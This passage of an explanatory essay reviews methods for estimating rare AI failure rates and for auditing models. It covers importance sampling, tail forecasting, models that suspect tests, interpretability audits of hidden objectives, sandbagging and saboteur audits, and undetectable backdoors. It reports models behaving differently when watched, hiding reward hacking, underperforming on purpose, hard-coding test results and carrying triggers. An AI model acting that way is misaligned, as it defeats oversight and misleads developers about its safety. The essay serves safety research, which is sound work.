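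Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, the test cases are not a random sample of real use, and the 3/n bound does not apply, however large n is.

Bloomfield and Rushby complain that developers speak of existential risk and then rely on "red teams", groups of testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. In aviation, assuring the most critical software typically costs more than developing it. I find the complaint about effort convincing, but I am less convinced by the implied demand for a number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a leading international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult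 to demonstrate with statistical tests. A developer who claimed a risk of 10⁻⁹ for a model today would have no evidence for it, and the word "low" is at least less misleading. Developers could now define "low" by stating which harms it covers, over what period and number of users, and which observation would make them withdraw the claim.

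## The case for measuring failures too rare to appear in tests

Ordinary testing takes too long to confirm a very low failure rate because testers must wait for failures that hardly ever happen. Some researchers try to shorten the wait by making failures more common, then correcting their estimates for the change. Others extrapolate from inputs that came close to causing a failure, or look for signs of risk in a network's structure. If these methods worked on large models, a developer could replace a risk rating such as "low" with a number.

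### Why the chance is rarely zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. No token's probability is exactly zero, so every possible answer, including harmful ones, has some chance of appearing.

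Most safety training changes the probabilities of a model's answers without removing any of them. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that a harmful answer that was possible before such training therefore remains possible afterwards, though less likely. The software that picks each token can remove some answers. If it chooses only among the ten most probable tokens at each step, the model can never give an answer that needs a less probable one, but some harmful answers may use only top-ten tokens.

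Dutt and colleagues also put safety filters around several models. With more filtering, the rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. The researchers identified harm by keywords, though, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless text containing an alarming word.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Let D(x) be the chance that a given use involves input x, and let p(x) be the chance that the model's answer to x is harmful. Then

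P(harm) = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

Suppose the maintenance agent wrongly deletes a table in one task in a million. This could be because one bug report in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the deletion, or because every report carries a one-in-a-million chance of it. The average risk is the same, but testers need different methods to find it. If every report carries the same chance, they can run any one of them over and over. To find a trigger phrase, they need to try new reports, because rerunning the same one reveals nothing new. The fix also differs, since the company could block a dangerous phrase but not every bug report.

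Real systems probably have both problems. Most studies measure one and hold the other fixed, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

To study rare outputs, Angell and colleagues gave five small safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests from a public benchmark. They first took one answer per request using greedy sampling, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful.

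| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are percentages of requests, not answers. If each answer to a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is about 63%. So a request can count in the last column even if the model handles it safely 9,999 times out of 10,000.

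### Sampling from an altered model

This experiment took more than three million answers per model. To measure a chance of one in a billion in the same way, researchers would need billions of answers to a single request. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, reduces the number of answers needed. Researchers make an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from it, and then correct for the alteration.

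Write p(y | x) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to input x, and q(y | x) for the altered model's probability of giving the same answer. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers y₁, …, yₖ from the altered model, the researchers calculate

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x).

The fraction p/q is the reweighting step. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the q in the fraction cancels the altered model's own probability of producing the answer:

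Σ q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · h(y) = Σ p(y | x) · h(y), summed over all answers y.

The sum on the right is the original model's risk. The cancellation works only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

For example, suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model does so half the time, with every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. About 250 of 500 samples would be harmful, so the estimate would be

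(1/500) × 250 × (1/5,000) = 0.0001,

which is correct. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers at all.

Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for measuring flattery and made-up facts in answers to innocent questions, and it helped most where these were rare.

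However, the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples, so they can confirm risks only down to about 1 in 10,000. The method also produces much smaller figures, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the experiment doesn't show whether those are right.

### When the altered model misses a way to fail

Suppose the maintenance agent has a 5 in 100,000 chance of deleting a table and the same chance of destroying it by overwriting it with an empty backup. The altered agent deletes the table half the time but overwrites it only once in a million runs. A sample of 500 of the altered agent's runs would almost certainly contain deletions and no overwrites, so the estimate would be about 5 in 100,000, half the true risk.

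About one such sample in 2,000 would include an overwrite. That run would have a weight of 50 and would raise the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The average over many samples is still correct, but nearly every individual estimate is too low, and researchers can't tell this from the sample. The error would be far worse if overwriting were the agent's main way of failing.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to avoid this by checking how uneven the weights are while they train the altered model, and keeping it closer to the original when the weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in their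 most verifiable tests, even with training included.

The estimates were still rough, with 95% of repeated estimates typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth for these very rare events in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. But the researchers chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether certain tokens appear, and harm is seldom so easy to define.

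Long tasks make the weights less stable. The weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at every step, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length first. They suggest extending the method to conversations, which would require simulating the user. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

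### Extending a line from the worst test results

Even a precise estimate of the risk from one input is a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a request asking how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

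Developers therefore need to know how badly a model will fail on the worst input in real use, but they can test only a small share of inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that worst case from the inputs that come closest to causing a failure. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples.

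They first measure p, the probability of the harmful behaviour, for each test query, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The two logarithms spread out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, assumes that for high scores the logarithm of this fraction lies close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b, with a < 0.

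They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one for which S = 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

In the made-up example below, −ln p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
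| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would probably see no failures. But according to the forecast, the next 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes the behaviour about once in seven tries.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that Claude models would give one particular harmful answer, because they could calculate it without repeated sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

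Forecasts of the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the misses were very large. Even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of

(1.7 − 0.72 × 1) / 0.28 = 3.5 orders of magnitude,

or more than 3,000-fold. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors stayed below two percentage points. The forecast was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

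They also forecast whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. All these results assume that queries in testing and deployment come from the same distribution.

### One input in a hundred million

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give an example in which this kind of forecast could go wrong. A chat model normally refuses improper requests, but about one prompt in 100 million is likely to get past its refusals. The developer tests a million prompts, and users then send ten billion. The expected numbers of dangerous prompts are

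in testing: 1,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.01,

in use: 10,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 100.

Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A million tests have about a 99% chance of including no such prompt, but over ten billion uses, users will almost certainly send some, and about a hundred failures are expected. By the 3/n rule, a million tests without a failure support an upper limit of three failures per million, or 30,000 in ten billion uses. That limit is correct but too loose to show that the expected number is about a hundred.

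The forecast can do better only if milder cases in the test show some sign of the danger. If the dangerous prompts are extreme versions of a common kind, some test prompts will be milder versions of them, and their scores will raise the line. But if the dangerous prompts are a separate kind, such as bug reports in an obsolete text encoding that the agent misreads, the test scores will contain no evidence of them.

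The forecast assumes that the curve of scores stays straight well beyond the tested range and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will score highest in use. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic in a dataset, measuring risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among another 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large.

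They divide the error into parts:

forecast − worst score in use = T + C − G + a small remainder.

T is random noise from having only one test set, and it usually makes the forecast too high. C comes from curvature in the line and can push the forecast either way. G, the least visible error, appears when the test set lacks a dangerous kind of input. It can only push the forecast down, which makes the system look safer than it is.

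### Training a model to fail predictably

C and G depend on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "use" part. They forecast the worst scores in the "use" part and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

Training a model only to be more predictable can make it more likely to fail. In one experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve predictability by raising a risk score.

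With that safeguard, training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in a simple maze with traps, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of roughly eight and four. The worst-case risk also fell in both. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible improved forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. Their score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, but the untrained model had leaked the password in 388.

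A more serious limitation is that the training sets contained the rare, dangerous kinds of input, even though the small test sets usually did not. The method makes a model more predictable on kinds of failure that developers already have examples of. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test it on kinds missing from the training data, so there is no evidence yet that it helps with those.

They also argue for extrapolation over importance sampling because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. For example, a company running an altered maintenance agent that destroys databases half the time would have to be very sure that its sandbox could contain the agent.

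### A lower bound that holds for certain

Importance sampling and extrapolation could overestimate or underestimate the true risk. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on it.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a choice of token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree is too large to search completely, but a program can search the parts that seem most likely to contain harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those it finds. If it finds three, with probabilities of 4, 1 and 0.5 in ten million, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt is at least 5.5 in ten million, since any harmful answers the search missed would add to the total.

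The bound holds even if the program searches badly, because missing harmful answers only lowers it. The bound does assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes next, so the program can stop there and count the whole branch as harmful.

A lower bound of 5.5 in ten million proves that the model is not safe enough if the company tolerates a risk of one in a billion on this prompt. If the company tolerates one in a million, the bound doesn't show whether the model is safe enough, because the true risk could be just above the bound or close to 100%. Even a bound of zero would not show that the model is safe, since the search may have missed the harmful answers.

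To prove with the same tree that the risk is below one in a million, the program would instead have to find complete, harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability. This may be possible for a model that answers only yes or no, but longer answers spread the probability over far too many branches.

In their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues found lower bounds of at most about one in a million, and often far smaller, while the upper limits from ordinary sampling were between about 4% and 28%. The upper limits are so loose partly because the researchers allowed only about 1,000 tokens per test, enough for between ten and a hundred answers. A bigger budget would reduce these limits, but only as quickly as ordinary testing does.

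### Estimating risk from a network's structure

All these methods need some bad or nearly bad behavior to measure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the more ambitious aim of estimating how often a network would cause a catastrophe, even if no one has found an input on which it does.

Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the risk is

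(1/100)^20 = 10^−40.

Nobody could measure that by sampling. But as with layers of safeguards, a single shared cause could make the true risk vastly higher.

One way to find such structure is to work through the network layer by layer. Researchers describe the distribution of values in one layer with a simple formula, calculate roughly how the next layer will change it, and continue to the output. The Alignment Research Center considers this method fundamentally flawed because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no fact about its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but the method would treat them as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

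No method is likely to give accurate estimates for every network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. The researchers hope only to detect a system that would cause a catastrophe on purpose. They argue that a well-meaning system would hardly ever stumble into a complicated harmful plan, while one that only pretends to be well-meaning would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it. This would make the second system's risk so much higher that even a crude estimate could reveal the difference.

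Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early methods of this kind on models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs in eight simple ways, such as stringing together English words, and used the methods to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

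One structural method splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs. The Alignment Research Center likewise reports that its methods had not surpassed importance sampling.

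Wu and Hilton remain interested in the structural approach because importance sampling has to find a bad input. If the search fails, the estimate is close to zero even if the model is very dangerous. But their tests used tiny models and looked for a single token, which is much easier to recognise than a catastrophe.

### Deciding which outputs count as harmful

Every method here needs a judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, to label outputs as harmful or harmless. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

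s · p + f · (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. If p is one in a million, s is 90% and f is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times too high, and nearly all of it comes from the judge's mistakes.

This matters for the experiment with 10,000 answers per request. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The judge in the experiment seems to have been more accurate, since it flagged Olmo-3-7B's answers to only 17.9% of requests. Its false alarms on that model therefore cannot have been much more common than about 1 in 50,000 answers. If it was equally reliable on Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms explain at most a quarter of the 74%.

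Cruder judges cause more problems. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues flagged answers using a list of forbidden words. When one prompt asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, some of the flagged answers warned that this was illegal and then named a general-purpose networking tool. The mathematics is sound, but it proves a minimum chance that the model will print a listed word, which is not quite the same as a minimum chance of harm.

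If a judge detects only one harmful output in ten, the estimated rate of harm will be ten times too low, which is tolerable when the realistic answers range from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. It is much worse if the judge never detects a certain kind of harm, because the measured rate for that kind will be zero however common it is.

The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker but trusted AI as the judge, giving it extra time, and letting it question the stronger system and run experiments. A deceptive system could still pass if it knew of a harmful action that the judge could not recognise. The researchers say they do not know how to build a reliable judge, though they expect this to be easier than estimating the probabilities.

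For the maintenance agent, a short program can count missing records, so the company could reasonably hope to measure the chance of losing them. But if the agent's odd workaround reveals a secret flaw in a cryptographic library, a program can count that harm only if somebody thought of it beforehand. These methods can estimate the probability of known kinds of failure, but not of failures that nobody has described.

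### Tests that resemble use

A failure's probability also depends on which inputs researchers sample. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so the researchers could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

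It reaches a rare event in stages. The researchers might start with random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts, and again keep the top tenth. After three such rounds, if a fifth of the current prompts cause the behaviour, its estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

This can take as few as 200 evaluations. But the method builds its prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, so the prompts may not resemble anything a user would write. A different conversion also gives different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

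They add that OpenAI has a method that simulates realistic conversations, but that it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. So researchers can currently choose between realistic inputs, which produce too few failures to count, and artificial inputs, which give a precise estimate but not of the failure rate in real use. Developers could narrow this gap by sampling from past conversations, as Jones and colleagues suggest, though these will not include new uses or inputs that attackers have yet to invent.

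### Models that suspect a test

Realistic inputs are not enough if the model can still tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

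Considering the possibility of a test does not by itself mean that a model changes its behaviour. But suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise causes harm in 1% of tasks. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and in 10% of real tasks, the rates of harm are

in testing: 0.04 × 1% = 0.04%,

in use: 0.90 × 1% = 0.9%.

The real failure rate is more than 22 times the measured one. Importance sampling would not correct this, because it estimates how the original model responds to the test prompt, and that model responds well to prompts that look like tests.

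The methods are more useful against a model that cannot tell tests from real use. Such a model might still cause harm at random, rarely enough to pass testing but often enough to succeed eventually, because it will spend far more time in use than in tests. Such harm would be an ordinary rare output, so importance sampling could in principle measure it. The Alignment Research Center describes a harder case, in which a system waits for a particular input that it expects to see in use but that its testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

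Jones and colleagues also propose using their forecasts after release, by tracking the highest risk score among real queries and estimating how much longer the system can run before a failure becomes likely. A chatbot would then face real queries instead of test questions, but its users would already be exposed to the risk. For the maintenance agent, the company would have to rerun logged tasks on a copy of its servers, which the agent might recognize as a copy.

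## Whether reading a model's internals can reveal unanticipated failures

Interpretability researchers study a model's computation directly, hoping to find failures that nobody defined beforehand, even in models that can recognise when they are being tested. They have found some behaviours that colleagues deliberately hid in models, but they still can't explain enough of any large network to put a limit on its risk.

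### The hope

Understanding how a model reaches its answers could help researchers predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested. Suppose again that the maintenance agent treats any table with "temp" in its name as disposable. Testers would discover this only if they included a table with such a name that held live data. A researcher might instead find the internal pattern that marks a table as disposable and notice that it responds to the name and ignores the contents. The researcher could then predict the failure before the agent deleted anything.

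Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case about jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and people can currently discover one only by trying it. Amodei suggests that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

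Another version of the argument is that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers by giving the answers they wanted, but faking its internal computation would presumably be much harder. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but now thinks it overstates what interpretability can do.

### What a claim about every input would require

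Let f(x) be a score for how strongly a network favours some harmful action on input x, and suppose it takes the action when the score exceeds τ. An interpretation offers a simpler function g(x) that people can understand. To prove that the network never takes the action, they would need some number δ such that, for every input x,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ and g(x) ≤ τ − δ.

The network's score could then never exceed τ. But researchers usually report an average error over a sample of inputs, which is a much weaker guarantee. If g is exactly right on all but one input in a million, and wrong by 1,000 on that one, the average error is 0.001, so the network could still be the policy that behaves well everywhere except at x*.

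So the researchers would have to show that the unexplained part of the network cannot cause the action on any input. Nanda calls this the problem of proving a negative. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* quotes him asking how anyone could know they had not missed the deceptive part, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

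The commenter answers that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, so any gap in the explanation would reduce performance instead of hiding a danger. Another commenter agrees in principle, but knows of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20–50% of the small part of a model it tries to explain. A further reply adds that even the "understood" part could carry unwanted behaviour, because researchers' labels for what they find are only approximate.

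Interpretability has some advantage in finding harms that nobody defined in advance, since a researcher may notice an odd mechanism, such as the rule about "temp", without looking for anything in particular. But someone still has to recognise that the mechanism could cause harm, which would be hard when the harm is as indirect as the cryptographic workaround.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

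As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Most interpretability methods try to work out what these numbers represent.

A probe is the simplest method. Researchers collect activations h from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and choose weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · h + b

is high for one group and low for the other. They can then score new answers. A probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but it leaves unexplained how the model computed that information and whether the model uses it. Researchers have checked it only on inputs for which they had labels, and it looks only for what they labelled. Even so, Nanda told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, because they are simple and boring and they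 work.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can turn up something nobody was looking for. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + error.

Each d is a feature, and each a is how active it is. Researchers guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it most. The error term is the part of the activations that the method leaves out. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Identifying the features also does not explain how later layers use them.

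Coverage of inputs is even more limited. For the auditing benchmark described below, researchers ran their autoencoder on 50 general prompts, at one layer of the model, and kept the 50 most active features for each token. A feature that is active only on rare inputs would probably not appear in the results.

Circuit tracing follows the computation behind a single answer through a model's layers. Researchers replace parts of the model with more readable components, then draw a graph of which features influence which others. When Anthropic's researchers introduced their version in 2025, the readable replacement chose the same next token as the original model about half the time, and they found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Most importantly for residual risk, each graph explains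 one prompt, so even a large collection of graphs covers only the prompts that researchers chose to trace.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single percentage of the model that people understand. They are also all averages or samples, so they can't support a claim about every input, which requires knowing the worst case.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

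The best-known positive evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was a preference for answers that end with film recommendations. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

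The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters, but it does not show how much interpretability helped, because the training data contained documents about the flaws. The auditors' sparse autoencoder also had an advantage because Marks's team had trained it on those same documents, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

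The replication used an ordinary autoencoder instead. After the researchers trained the model not to reveal its objective, conversations designed to draw it out almost never worked. But among the 20 most active features, one became active when the model exploited quite different flaws, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. In the original model, that feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might easily have overlooked it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not already know the model's objective.

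Three successes out of four is also very little data. If the teams were equivalent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%, and all four studied the same model. Suppose, generously, that an audit catches a hidden objective three times in four and never raises a false alarm. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has one, a clean audit lowers that chance to

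(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%.

That is a worthwhile reduction, but it is nowhere near the one in a million or one in a billion that safety engineers discuss.

### Audits of many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of one open model. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

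| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have a helper generate many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have a helper generate many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have a helper generate many openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and alter the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

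The three best tools do not use the model's internals. The five tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

A tool can make an audit worse by supplying false leads. The model with altered activations often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent can also fail to use good evidence. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

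Reading internals did help in some cases. One group of models gave responses that were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this once in 16 attempts by chatting with one such model, and eight times when it also had the autoencoder's features, which pointed towards AI governance and criticism of government. However, two of the tools that need no access to internals each succeeded 15 times.

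The way researchers build the test models also affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that success in audits without access to internals has a correlation of 0.79 with how readily a model talks about its planted bias. A high score may therefore depend more on the target's readiness to talk than on the auditor's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, and that a fault developing gradually throughout training might be harder to find.

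### Harmless models that look suspicious

An auditor also has to recognize harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the models that hid abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

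Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They flagged one guilty model on many tasks, but they also reacted to the distracting habits. The auditors therefore had contradictory evidence and no good way to decide which to trust.

In a second round, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Showing a guilty model one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, although it sometimes improved the harmless models too. This is encouraging because developers can remove hidden underperformance without identifying it first. But the guilty models had learned a simple rule, to underperform unless a password was present, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for hiding its abilities might not respond so easily.

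### Audits before release

Developers already use some of these methods to check real models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic then used the agent on Claude 4, where it found behaviours that the company later reported, including a tendency that researchers named the "spiritual bliss" state.

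*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it. A human auditor with about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated summary alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because it missed incriminating transcripts among thousands of others.

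Both audits relied mainly on behaviour rather than internals. Researchers have made more limited use of internals to counter a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this in Claude Sonnet, where simply adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than complex methods.

In all the experiments with planted behaviours, the auditors knew that there was, or might well be, something specific to find. A developer with a new model does not know that, and has no list of its hidden behaviours to check whether the search is complete. The agent in *AuditBench* succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right, but a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which, if any, were true.

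### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools would presumably raise these success rates, but cryptography sets a limit that they cannot remove, at least for some models trained by a malicious person. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor, a secret way to change the program's decision on any application by altering a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

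The simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program behaves normally unless certain digits in a loan application contain a valid signature of the rest of the application, in which case it approves the loan. The company holds the key, so it can trigger this backdoor whenever it likes. If a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being valid, a bank that tried a billion applications per second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of triggering it.

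No amount of testing would reveal this, but someone who read the program might notice the signature check. The second construction is hard to detect even by inspection. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which training starts by choosing random features of the input and then learns only how much weight to give each one. The company follows the method, except that its "random" numbers contain a secret pattern. The bank can examine the whole model, the training data and even the random numbers, and still have no efficient way to tell the model from one made with truly random numbers.

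The proof needs several assumptions:

- The trainer is malicious and controls the random numbers.
- The inspector can use only methods whose running time does not grow too fast with the size of the model.
- A certain mathematical problem, related to those that protect some encrypted messages, is hard to solve.
- The model is of the right kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, for a random network with one hidden layer.

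The paper leaves open whether its result extends to other common training methods, so the result has not been proved for large language models. It also does not imply that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor by accident, because the construction depends on someone choosing the pattern deliberately.

It also concerns only detection, and the bank could protect itself in other ways. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It could also add noise to each application before the program processes it, which would disrupt the signal, but only if the bank knew roughly how large the secret changes were.

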